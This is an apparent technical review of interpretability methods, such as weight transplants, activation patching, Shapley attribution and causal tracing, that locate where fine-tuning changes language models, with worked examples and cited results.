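| All | 0 | +2 | +7 |

Li and colleagues base their conclusion on the finding that only transplanting the middle and late layers together raised the score in all three recipes. But the gains are small. With 500 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so gains of 1 and 3 points could be noise. In two recipes the donor was hardly better than the recipient, so there was almost no improvement to locate. By far the largest gain, 19 points, came from transplanting the *early* layers of MMR1, and that hybrid did much better than its donor.

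Li and colleagues also measured how often a model solved a problem both from an image and from a written description of it. Transplanting the middle and late layers raised this score by 3 to 5 points, and transplanting the early and middle layers raised it by 2 to 8, so neither test ties the gain specifically to the late layers.

To see which layers are necessary, they repeated the reinforcement learning for OpenMMReasoner with one group of layers frozen.

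| Frozen layers | Reasoning (%) | Solved from both image and description (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 26 | 21 |
| None | 34 | 29 |
| Early | 36 | 31 |
| Middle | 38 | 29 |
| Late | 34 | 27 |

Freezing the late layers left the reasoning score at 34%, the same as with normal training, although the paper describes a pronounced drop. The second score fell by 2 of the 8 points gained. Reasoning could therefore improve without changes in the late layers. Other layers could have compensated, as they did in the translation models of Thompson and colleagues, and freezing the middle and late layers together would test that. The reasoning scores are also far below the 78% in the transplant experiment, so the test conditions must have differed.

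### Whether all three can be right

The three claims divide a model by type of matrix, by the gradient of each weight and by depth. They could all be true if the weights that matter most have small gradients and belong to output matrices in the middle and late layers. A matrix can change a lot during training and still have small gradients, because a gradient measures how sensitive the finished model is to its weights, not how far they moved.

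The claims could also all be true in a weaker sense. Reasoning training may leave useful changes in many places, so that transplanting any of several sets raises the score. The evidence fits this version better, since Yang and colleagues got gains without singling out the output matrices, and Li and colleagues got their largest gain from early layers. But reasoning can't depend on the output matrices alone if changes elsewhere are enough to produce it in the same model.

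An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-distilled version could separate these possibilities. They would be a good pair because the distilled model was trained directly from the original, and neither belongs to the Qwen family, in which even random training signals can raise scores, according to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026). Researchers could sort the weight changes into 12 groups by whether the weight is in an output matrix, whether its gradient is small or large, and whether its layer is early, middle or late. They would transplant each group into the original model, and separately undo it in the distilled one. As controls, they would use random sets of the same number of weights with similar changes. They would also need to test some groups together, in case the groups interact.

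If Shao and Wu are right, the output matrices should account for the gain regardless of their gradients, and undoing their changes should hurt the distilled model most. If Yang and colleagues are right, small-gradient weights outside the output matrices should work about as well as those inside. If depth is decisive, the middle and late groups should have the largest effect in both comparisons. Fully testing Li and colleagues' claim would also require a donor trained by reinforcement learning. The test should use hundreds of new problems, because a rise from 10% to 20% is only about 1.1 standard errors with 30 problems but about 4.5 with 500.

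## Copying weights compared with copying activations

Copying weights and copying activations can locate learned knowledge in different modules, because a copied activation is a result the donor network has already computed, while copied weights have to compute that result again from the recipient's own inputs.

### Two modules in a row

Suppose a model has two modules. The first multiplies its input by a, and the second multiplies the result by b. In the original model a = 1 and b = 3, and fine-tuning changes them to a = 2 and b = 4. For an input of 1, the original model outputs 3 and the fine-tuned model outputs 8.

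| Copied into the original model | Output | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| First module's weights | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.6 |
| First module's activation | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.6 |
| Second module's weights | 1 × 4 = 4 | 0.2 |
| Second module's activation | 8 | 1.0 |

The methods agree for the first module because it receives the same input in both models. They differ widely for the second module. Its activation already contains the effect of the change to a, so copying it closes the whole gap, and would do so even if fine-tuning had not changed b. In that case, copying the second module's weights would do nothing.

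Copying weights can mislead in the other direction. The two weight transplants have recovery scores of 0.6 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 of full recovery comes from the interaction between the modules. If a module depends on an input that only the fine-tuned model supplies, transplanting its weights alone can fail even though fine-tuning changed them in an important way.

### The heads behind better entity tracking

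Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to learn why fine-tuning on arithmetic makes a language model better at keeping track of objects. The method runs two models on the same text and copies activations from one to the other. Their prompts named seven boxes and the object in each, as in "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ended with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B completed 66% of the prompts correctly, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, each completed 82% correctly.

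The researchers searched Llama-7B for the attention heads that do this task and found 72, in four groups. They then repeated the search in Goat-7B and found 175.

| Group | Heads in Llama-7B | Heads in Goat-7B | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | 39 | Appear to collect information about the phrase that names the box |
| Position detectors | 20 | 40 | Determine where in the text the right object is |
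| Position transmitters | 7 | 28 | Pass that position to the last token |
| Value fetchers | 40 | 68 | Use the position to find the object and copy it to the last token |

The original 72 heads also accounted for most of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. When Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of each of the other heads with its average, Goat-7B still scored 73% and FLoat-7B 72%. They conclude that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism rather than building a new one.

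They then ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and overwrote the output of one group of heads in Llama-7B with the fine-tuned model's. Copying the value fetchers' output raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the position transmitters' output also raised accuracy substantially.

This shows that the improvement reaches the answer through the value fetchers, and that Llama-7B's other layers can use the output these heads produce after fine-tuning. The value fetchers' own weights may not have improved, though. These heads come last in the chain and their output contains the object's name, so copying it also copies any improvement in the earlier groups. The gain from the position transmitters suggests that some of the improvement comes from those earlier groups. Transplanting the value fetchers' weights would show how much these heads contribute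 by themselves.

Another result from Prakash and colleagues suggests that Llama-7B already had most of the ability. When they kept only the heads on Goat-7B's list active in Llama-7B and replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages, accuracy rose from 66% to 77%. This closed 69% of the gap without copying any weights or activations from the donor. They suspect that some of the other heads work against the right answer. If so, fine-tuning may have helped partly by overcoming this interference.

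### An internal direction as a yardstick

Sun and colleagues compared the two kinds of copying directly, mainly using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. They took the tasks from IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing only in capital letters.

Whether a model follows such an instruction shows only over a whole answer, so the probability of one token is a poor measure of success. The researchers looked for a direction inside the model instead. They ran the instruction-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in the residual stream:

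v = average over prompts of ( z with instruction − z without instruction )

Here z is the vector at a fixed token in one layer. They computed v for each layer, added it to the base model at that layer and measured how much performance improved. They used the layer with the greatest improvement as the standard for comparison. For all six tasks, this layer was in the middle or later part of the network.

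Sun and colleagues scored individual components, each either one attention head or one neuron of a feed-forward block. To score a component by weights, they put its fine-tuned weights into the base model. To score it by activations, they ran both models on the same prompt and copied the component's activation, as Prakash and colleagues did. Either score is the recovery score averaged over prompts, with performance measured by how well z lines up with v.

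Testing every neuron in the 13-billion-parameter model by exact replacement took about 20 days of computing, so the researchers also used an estimate that took 28 seconds. For each neuron, the estimate multiplies each weight's change during fine-tuning by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, then adds up the products. It is useful for finding candidates, but it misses many important neurons in large models. Of the 1,000 neurons that exact replacement ranked highest, it found 80% in the smallest model but only 49% in the largest.

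### Early neurons or middle-layer heads

On the capital-letters task, copying weights gave the highest scores mostly to neurons in early layers, while copying activations gave higher scores to attention heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons. The two sets of top-scoring components overlapped little. Sun and colleagues infer that early neurons hold the learned change and that middle-layer heads gather the resulting signals and pass them on.

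Based on the worked example, the two methods should give similar scores to an early component, because it receives nearly the same input in both models. A later component's activation also contains the changes made before it, so copying activations should raise its score relative to the scores of early components.

The comparison is harder for heads than for neurons. Sun and colleagues transplanted all of a neuron's weights, but only the query and output matrices of a head. Many recent models share key and value matrices between heads, so replacing those would change several heads at once. Copying a head's activation transfers the effect of all four matrices. The masks of Panigrahi and colleagues had favoured value matrices, so leaving these out could make attention look less important than it is. Llama-2-13B does not share key and value matrices between heads, so complete heads could be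 tested in that model.

Sun and colleagues checked the roles they had assigned by removing groups of high-scoring components and, separately, by restoring groups, which they did by copying the components' fine-tuned weights into the base model. The table shows the results for the capital-letters task.

| Components | When removed | When restored in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads before the yardstick layer, ranked by activations | Performance drops sharply after a few | Limited recovery |
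| Neurons before the yardstick layer, ranked by weights | Larger drop | Much stronger recovery |
| Heads after the yardstick layer | Some are important | Weak recovery |
| Neurons after the yardstick layer | Performance drops rapidly | Much stronger recovery than heads |

The heads seem necessary but not sufficient, as one would expect of components that pass on a signal. If the base model doesn't produce the signal, better heads can't pass it on. But the restoration test moves weights, so it favours components that were selected by moving weights. Restoring the early neurons and the middle-layer heads together, then comparing the result with restoring each group alone, would show how much they depend on each other.

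The early neurons also interact. Removing a fairly small set of them made performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Scoring neurons one at a time cannot measure this effect.

As another check, Sun and colleagues traced which earlier neurons fed into the 20 heads with the highest activation scores. Averaged over the heads and tasks, the overlap with the neurons found by copying weights was 34% to 37%, depending on the model. That is far more than chance would give among hundreds of thousands of neurons, but some overlap is expected because both methods multiply weight changes by gradients.

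The weights that determine when a neuron activates mattered more than those that determine what it adds to the residual stream. Hong and colleagues similarly found that restoring the vectors stored in the feed-forward blocks of unlearned models had almost no effect. In both cases, fine-tuning seems to have mainly changed when stored content is used.

The neurons were partly specific to each instruction. When Sun and colleagues restored the top 2,000 early neurons for one task and tested the hybrid on all six, it usually improved most on the task used to select those neurons. This agrees with Panigrahi and colleagues' finding that different tasks have nearly separate masks.

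The researchers also used the scores to merge fine-tuned models, weighting each component toward the model in which it scored higher. This produced the best average in three of four combinations of coding, mathematics and instruction models. The merged coding and instruction model scored 54.0 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 35.5 for the instruction model alone. It also outscored the coding model, so preserving the instruction model's components can't fully explain the result.

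All these findings come from six IFEval tasks. Sun and colleagues left out the remaining tasks because the direction v was too weak to use as a reference for measurement. The six tasks are therefore instructions that the model represents largely along one direction. An instruction that the model represents in several places, or differently for each prompt, might depend on other components.

### A mature head in an early checkpoint

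The donor and recipient can also be two checkpoints from the same training run. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) did this in *Copying Before Suppression* with Pythia models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The models had to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once.

Early in training, the models scored the wrong name higher than the right one. At the worst checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter model, the right name outscored the repeated one in only 31.7% of sentences, although the model was still getting better at predicting ordinary text. By the end of training, one attention head in each model played a large part in lowering the repeated name's score. In the smallest model, this head gave 93% of its attention to the second "John" when predicting the next word, up from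 less than 1% at the early checkpoint.

Dahiya and Blondin copied the mature head's query, key, value and output weights into the same head at the early checkpoint, with no further training. They measured the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names, which is positive when the right name scores higher.

| Parameters | Early checkpoint | With the mature head's weights | Final checkpoint | Recovery score (%) | Eight random heads instead (%) |
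|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.75 | +0.85 | +3.79 | 35.3 | −4.7 |
| 410 million | −0.70 | +1.88 | +3.09 | 67.9 | 10.7 |
| 1 billion | −0.54 | +0.98 | +3.23 | 40.5 | 5.9 |

In every model, copying one mature head was enough to reverse the wrong preference on average. Copying eight other mature heads, chosen at random, had a much smaller effect, so the gain didn't come simply from having some better-trained weights. However, the random sets excluded the heads that most directly support the right name, so this control does not show that only the one head could help. In the 410-million-parameter model, also copying eight of those supporting heads raised the recovery score to 88.1%.

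The head had learned a new operation by the end of training, not just a stronger version of an old one. When Dahiya and Blondin multiplied the early head's output by 16 in the smallest model, the model still chose the right name in only 36.3% of sentences. The transplanted head had to work with the early checkpoint's own activations, so that checkpoint must already have held usable information about the repetition.

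Copying the mature head's output instead of its weights worked less well, so copied activations can deliver less than copied weights. Copying the output raised the difference between the names by 0.58 in the smallest model (a recovery score of about 13%) and by 0.75 in the 410-million-parameter model (about 20%). Copying the weights raised it by 1.60 and 2.58. Copying the output of another head of similar strength changed it by +0.01 and −0.35.

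Dahiya and Blondin treat the two experiments as answers to different questions and do not explain why copying the weights had a larger effect than copying the activations. One possible reason is that the copied activations suit the mature model, whose way of representing names may have changed over more than 140,000 training steps. The transplanted weights compute their output from the early checkpoint's own representation of the name, so that output may be easier for its later layers to use. Measuring how much each output lowers the repeated name's score in the early checkpoint would test this.

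The final model could usually choose the right name without the mature head. Replacing the head's output with an average cut the difference between the names by roughly half or more, but the model still chose correctly in 78% to 99% of sentences. Other components in the final model can therefore do much of what the head does.

### Swapping attention patterns between training stages

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used both kinds of copying to study why language models give up a right answer when a prompt hints at a wrong one, as in "I think the answer is B". They identified a few attention heads that account for much of this behaviour and asked whether training a model as an assistant had created the behaviour in those heads.

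They copied these heads' query and output weights from the base model into Tulu-3, an assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B. Tulu-3 had followed the hint on 80% of the test prompts, and the hybrids followed it on 81% to 82%. To check that weight transplants could change this behaviour at all, they copied Tulu-3's early layers into the base model, which then followed hints more often. The difference between the two models therefore doesn't lie in the chosen heads' query and output weights. It could still lie in earlier layers, which determine those heads' inputs.

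The next comparison was between two later stages of training in Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. The first checkpoint had been trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and the second had also been trained with reinforcement learning. Hints usually affected the second checkpoint more. On one set of 455 questions, reinforcement learning increased a hint's effect on the probability of the wrong answer by 5 percentage points in Tulu.

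To find where this change took effect, Gupta and colleagues replaced each checkpoint's attention patterns in six middle layers with those the other checkpoint produced on the same prompt. Each checkpoint used its own weights for everything else. For hints that suggest an answer, the swap closed 61% to 73% of the difference between checkpoints. It worked in both directions and in both model families, and the models still answered correctly when the prompt contained no hint.

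Replacing attention in six layers might change a model's answers just by disturbing the model, so the researchers repeated the swap in randomly chosen layers. They decided in advance that the middle layers must have more than twice the effect of the strongest random set. OLMo passed this test, but Tulu failed because some random sets closed 63% to 74% of the difference. Those sets all included layer 17, which contains the head that contributes most to following the hint.

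Gupta and colleagues then drew 20 new random sets for each model, leaving out the middle layers, layer 17 in Tulu and the other layers known to contain important heads. None closed as much as 30% of the difference, which shows that the effect is not a general result of disturbing the model. The middle layers are not the only place where a swap works, however, because the first round had already found another. On two other kinds of hint, the swap closed 48% to 78% of the difference in three of four cases, and in the fourth there was no clear difference to close.

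The researchers also swapped the queries, keys and values separately. In OLMo, swapping the queries alone closed 54% to 57% of the difference. In Tulu, swapping any one of the three closed 33% to 50%, with the queries highest. Much of the change is therefore in the queries that the middle layers use to select information from the prompt.

Like copying attention patterns between vision transformers, the swap doesn't show which weights changed, because the patterns also depend on earlier layers. Copying the weights of the six layers from one checkpoint to the other would show how much of the change arises in those layers. Nief and colleagues' method, which can move weights at chosen tokens, could show whether the changed weights act while the model reads the hint or when it answers.

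### Information that can be read but not moved

Activation copying can also fail when a simple classifier finds the relevant information in the model. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied the carry in written addition, such as the 1 carried to the tens column in 17 + 25. The models were two checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after the full training, which included reinforcement learning.

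Linear probes could detect the incoming carry in both checkpoints. At the end of the prompt, they averaged 71% accuracy for the earlier checkpoint and 74% for the later one, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common answer. To test whether the models used this information, Dalton made pairs of problems that differed in one carry. If copying activations from one problem to the other moved the carry, exactly one digit of the answer should change.

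The test also covered transplants between the two checkpoints, which raised a further difficulty. Activations from another checkpoint can shift the answer just by being slightly unfamiliar to the recipient. Dalton therefore copied activations for the *same* problem as a control and subtracted the effect:

carry effect = preference after copying from the opposite-carry problem − preference after copying from the same problem

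Preference here means how much more strongly the model predicts the digit that the opposite carry would produce than the original digit. The subtraction removes the effect of copying between checkpoints, leaving the effect of the carry.

Dalton tried 31 positions between layers and three lengths of text on 16 practice problems, then tested the best setting on 64 new ones. Within each checkpoint, the average carry effect was slightly below zero (−0.006 and −0.016 nats), and the transplant never produced the complete answer that the other carry required. A follow-up on 15 pairs of naturally written solutions found positive effects on the digit, including for transplants between checkpoints. Dalton treats these results as exploratory because the controlled test had failed and the effects on the whole answer were much smaller than those on the digit.

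A more flexible method did little better. Dalton trained a program to find the part of the activations that encodes the carry and swap only that part. The swap covered about half of the residual stream's dimensions but produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% of cases for the earlier checkpoint and 12.5% for the later one. The carry may be spread over more tokens and layers than these methods swapped, or the models may add numbers without a separate carry.

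Copying the *written* reasoning had a clear effect. On ten problems that both checkpoints could solve without written reasoning, the earlier checkpoint had written a solution with a wrong answer. Given that solution, the earlier checkpoint repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the later one on seven. Text is an interface that both checkpoints can use, much like the shared token vocabulary that made speech encoders exchangeable.

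*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) also found that the interpretable coordinates it examined did not account for the performance gain. Similarly, Sun and colleagues' score would miss any component that helps a model follow instructions without moving it along the chosen direction.

Recovery scores for either kind of copying also rely on the hybrid's behaviour falling between that of its two parent models. The layer hybrids in *Represented but misread* could fall outside that range. When that happens, the combination has produced behaviour that neither parent showed, rather than a share of the donor's.

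## What a transplant can and cannot prove about location

When a hybrid behaves like neither of its parents, its parts have interacted in an extreme way. Milder interactions are common and can make the same module look essential in one experiment and unimportant in another.

### Insertion and removal

Suppose a network has two modules, A and B, and researchers test all four combinations of trained and untrained modules. The table gives the scores for two such networks.

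| Trained modules | Modules that need each other | Modules that overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Only A | 15 | 88 |
| Only B | 20 | 85 |
| Both | 90 | 90 |

In the network whose modules need each other, inserting the trained A into the untrained network raises the score from 10 to 15, so insertion credits A with 5 points. Removing A from the trained network lowers the score from 90 to 20, so removal credits A with 70. Both measurements are correct. B is untrained in the insertion test and trained in the removal test, and the interaction measures how much that matters:

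interaction = both − only A − only B + neither = 90 − 15 − 20 + 10 = 65

In the network with overlapping modules, A gets 78 points of credit from insertion but only 5 from removal. The interaction is 90 − 88 − 85 + 10 = −73. The credit from removal always equals the credit from insertion plus the interaction. The two networks are graded versions of the AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

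The points credited to the modules don't add up to the 80 points that training added in both networks. If the modules need each other, the losses from removing A and B separately total 145 points, while the gains from inserting them separately total 15. A study that only removes modules could therefore report that each one holds most of the ability.

Gupta and colleagues' attention swaps between two stages of Tulu-3 fit the overlapping pattern. Swapping the middle layers' attention patterns closed 72% of the difference between the checkpoints, and swapping those of layer 17 alone closed 68%. Swapping both closed 88%, so adding layer 17 to the middle layers closed only another 16 percentage points.

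### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, combines these measurements into one number per module. Imagine that the trained modules join the untrained network one at a time. For each possible order, one records how much the score rises when a module joins, and the module's Shapley value is the average over all orders. For the two modules that need each other, there are only two orders:

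- If A joins first, A adds 5 and B adds 75.
- If B joins first, B adds 10 and A adds 70.

A therefore gets (5 + 70)/2 = 37.5 points and B gets (75 + 10)/2 = 42.5. For the overlapping modules, A gets 41.5 and B gets 38.5.

*Neuron Shapley* (2020) applies the general formula to single neurons. If V(S) is the score when only the modules in set S are trained, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size that leave out module i, then with n modules:

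φ(i) = (1/n) · sum over all sets S without i of [ V(S with i) − V(S) ] / C(n−1, |S|)

The rule gives zero to a module that never changes the score, and equal values to two modules that always have the same effect. As *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) explains, the values also add up to the whole gain, which is 80 points here. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the method from a single score to whole outputs, such as the images a network generates.

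But the Shapley values don't show the difference between the two networks. In the first, neither module helps much alone, and in the second, either module alone is nearly enough, yet all four values lie between 37.5 and 42.5. This is because each module's value includes half of the interaction, whether positive or negative (for A in the first network, 5 + 65/2 = 37.5). A network with scores of 10, 47.5, 52.5 and 90 has no interaction, yet its Shapley values are the same as the first network's. Researchers who report Shapley values should therefore report the interactions too.

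The visual-reasoning study by Li, Li and Zhou is a real example because it tested every combination of early, middle and late layers. For the MMR1 recipe, its scores give Shapley values of +9.3 for the early layers, −7.7 for the middle layers and +0.3 for the late layers, which add up to the 2 points that separate donor and recipient. Inserting the early layers alone raised the score by 19 points, while removing them from the full donor lowered it by 1, so the value of 9.3 describes neither experiment well.

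Testing every combination is practical with three groups of layers, because it takes only eight networks. Treating each of the model's 28 layers separately would take about 268 million networks, so researchers have to sample or group the layers.

### The same function in different weights

Even a complete set of hybrids describes only the particular weights in the two checkpoints, and many different weights compute the same function. Suppose a network multiplies its input first by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂. For any invertible matrix M,

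W₂W₁ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)

The network on the right has different weights but gives the same output for every input. Transplanting one matrix can still give a different result. In the simplest case, the matrices are single numbers. Let the recipient have W₁ = 1 and W₂ = 1, so it turns an input of 1 into 1. The three donors in the table all turn the same input into 6.

| Donor's W₁ and W₂ | Output with the donor's W₁ | Recovery score | Output with the donor's W₂ | Recovery score |
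|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 1 | 6 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1.0 |

No test of the donors' behaviour could tell them apart, yet the transplants place the ability in W₁, in both matrices or in W₂.

No non-linear step separates the value and output matrices of an attention head, so one could move part of what training changed in a reasoning model's output matrices into its value matrices without changing its answers. This limits what Shao and Wu's swaps of output matrices can show about reasoning models in general.

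A feed-forward block has a non-linear function f between its matrices, so most choices of M would change its output. Reordering the hidden units does not. If P is a matrix that only reorders, then

W₂P⁻¹ · f(PW₁x) = W₂ · f(W₁x)

because f treats each unit separately. One can therefore transplant both matrices of the reordered block together, but not one alone.

Claims about location still hold after this kind of rewriting if they concern something that all the equivalent networks share, such as the function that a whole feed-forward block computes. The networks also share the information about the input that reaches a given layer, because an invertible map doesn't lose any. Claims about a single matrix or hidden unit hold only for the pair of checkpoints in which researchers tested them.

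Such a claim can still be true and useful. Someone who wants to repair a fine-tuned model may only need to know which of its matrices changed in an important way. If transplants between many independently trained pairs locate an ability in the same place, that is evidence that the ability tends to form there during training, but not that it has to.

Independently trained networks need to be aligned before a transplant, and even then it is easy to claim too much. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, trained five digit classifiers from different random starts. They rotated each donor's final layer to fit each recipient's activations, then tried to identify the donor from the resulting outputs, and were right for all 20 ordered pairs. They conclude only that a donor's signature is detectable. They did not test whether it can be transplanted or whether it would keep influencing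 the recipient afterwards.

### Late layers that depend on early ones

Rewriting W₁ and W₂ leaves their combined function unchanged. Training can also divide the same behaviour differently between distant layers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) measured this with the four combinations from the worked example, treating a model's early and late layers as the two modules.

Zhou ran the early layers of either a base model or a model fine-tuned from it, then passed the result to the late layers of either one. The score was taken at the first token on which the two original models disagreed. It is the raw score of the fine-tuned model's choice minus that of the base model's choice. The interaction is then

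C = (gain from the new late layers after the new early layers) − (gain from the new late layers after the base model's early layers)

A value near zero means the changed late layers work about equally well with either set of early layers. The table shows C for seven published models fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, all measured on the same 1,400 prompts, with the late part starting at layer 19 of 32.

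| Fine-tuned model | Interaction |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 (mathematics) | −0.54 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 |
| R1-Distill (reasoning) | +1.39 |
| Meta's Instruct version | +1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 |
| Tulu, after preference training | +1.73 |
| Tulu, final version | +2.20 |

Late layers can learn a lot without relying on the new early layers. On mathematics prompts, OpenMath2's late layers raised the score by 3.43 after the base model's early layers and by 3.28 after its own. By contrast, averaged over five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the new late layers added 2.44 in their own model but only 0.76 after the base model's early layers. Inserting them into the base model would therefore reveal less than a third of their effect.

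Published models differ in many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. Two fine-tuned versions of the same base model learned identical answers in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and reversed text. One version got the format request in ordinary words, and the other got it as a made-up code such as "DAX". Both followed the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. The codes raised the interaction in all six comparisons, by 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and by 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B.

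The direction of this effect is better established than its size. The three Qwen comparisons ranged from 3.05 to 9.50. When Zhou scored only the right token, without subtracting a competitor's score, the average rise for Qwen fell to 2.15, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 5.05. In two of the three Llama runs with codes, C was still negative. Zhou also scored single tokens rather than whole answers.

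Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers already recognise a familiar request but must learn what a new code means. Whatever the mechanism, two models that had learned the same answers divided the work differently among their layers. Which layers hold the JSON skill can therefore depend on how JSON was requested in the training examples.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show a similar dependence in a small test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to track a state that depended on the order of a sequence of moves. The best version had learned to write out the state after each move. In a layer-stitching check, its early and middle layers worked with the late layers of a weaker model, but strong late layers did not make up for weak early ones. Shih and colleagues give no scores for this check and treat it only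 as supporting evidence.

The strong late layers may still have learned something they couldn't use without the state from the early layers. Mai and colleagues compare a similar weakness in their image hybrids to object detection, where performance reliably rises and falls with the quality of the encoder. OpenMath2's late layers probably worked because the base model's early layers already supplied what they needed.

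### Whether a successful edit reveals location

Some researchers test a claimed location by editing the weights there. If editing one layer changes a model's output about the Eiffel Tower, that knowledge seems to be in that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether edits work best in the layers where a standard method locates a fact.

That method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. Researchers add noise to the subject of a sentence so the model no longer gives the right answer. They then restore the original activations in a few layers and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. Hase and colleagues edited facts mainly with ROME, which changes one feed-forward matrix so the model gives a chosen false answer.

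In a test of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already knew, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

ROME's edits were more than 96% successful in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success. This left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

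Hase and colleagues defend tracing by arguing that it answers a different question from editing. Tracing shows where activations carry a fact while the model answers, whereas editing shows where a change in the weights can alter the answer. Every layer adds its result to the same residual stream, so a strong edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, a failed edit doesn't refute a tracing result, and a successful edit doesn't confirm it.

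The defence fits later evidence that tracing is better at finding a broad region than an exact layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in hidden words in any order. Averaged over many facts, both tracing and editing had their strongest effects in early-to-middle feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token, but the best ranges did not match exactly. For single facts, the result can depend on wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing three versions of a prompt located the Eiffel Tower's city at layers 16, 12 and 20.

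Tracing can also help with editing in some cases. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) describes how to make a model that reads images and text forget particular people. Training only the feed-forward layers with the strongest tracing effect removed much of the model's knowledge of those people and preserved its other knowledge. Training random layers, or those with the weakest effect, made the model forget the people only when its other knowledge collapsed too. Attention layers also had a strong tracing effect, yet training them barely removed anything. Tracing was therefore useful only when combined with actual edits.

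Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, question whether a successful edit is evidence of location at all. They repeated an experiment that makes Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully by changing the output of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. These heads were chosen because linear probes on their activations best distinguished true answers from false ones.

With the original edit, which adds a fixed vector to each head's output, editing the selected heads worked far better than editing random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads now worked about as well as editing all the heads, but so did editing random sets of 16 heads. Without that comparison, the result for the selected heads would have looked like strong evidence that truthfulness is located there. Of 24 individual heads chosen at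 random, five each matched the edit to all the heads on their own, and none of the five had stood out in the probing test.

The original comparison with random heads unfairly favoured the selected heads, because the probes and the fixed vectors came from the same activations. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit by itself is little or no evidence of location. Their result covers one behaviour in one model, which is enough to show that such evidence can fail, but not that every ability is this easy to produce anywhere. Truthful answering may need only a small push towards knowledge the model already has, while a single random head probably couldn't supply a list of new facts.

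Plain transplants are less prone to this problem because nobody fits the donor's weights to the test. The problem returns when researchers search for a mask, fine-tune the hybrid or train a stitching layer. A stitching layer could even make use of clusters of random noise.

An edit can also work in a way the model doesn't normally use. Shih and colleagues added a vector at one layer to make two models perform a task such as translating into Spanish. In one model this had 54% of the effect of patching the right activations through all later layers, and in the other it had 82%. Copying in the activation that the model itself produces at that layer when doing the task had less than 2% of that effect. The added vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural difference between activations.

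The clearest test of the link between edits and location uses models in which the location is known. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the personal details of invented people, divided into groups. Training on each group's details could change only 5% of the weights, chosen at random for that group from most of the model's weights. They then applied existing unlearning methods and checked whether these changed the right weights. Their measure is the probability that a weight inside the true location scores higher than one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

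For email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, the best existing method made the model forget nearly as well as a method given the true location. But it scored only 0.515 for location, compared with 0.915 for the method given the location, so it had changed the model's answers almost without regard to where the information was. After an attack that trained the models further on other people's details, though, the model edited in the right place leaked the fewest addresses. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the two methods resisted the attack equally well.

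### Controls for a sound study

A sham transplant follows every step of the procedure but puts the recipient's own module back, so any change in the score must come from the procedure. When Zhou replaced a model's internal state with that same state, the output matched the original exactly. Gupta and colleagues ran the same test, and the output matched to four decimal places. If the hybrid gets further training, the sham needs it too, as in the self-transplants of Yosinski and colleagues. A sham can't show whether *any* trained weights would have helped, so the study also needs modules with the donor's weight statistics but none of its learned arrangement.

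Modules being compared also need to be the same size, because a larger transplant usually has more effect. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports layer swaps between two versions of a 64-layer code-writing model that differed in how often their programs ran out of time. Swapping 8 middle layers transferred about half of this difference, and swapping 32 transferred nearly all of it. A fair test would compare the 8 middle layers with 8 layers from elsewhere in the model.

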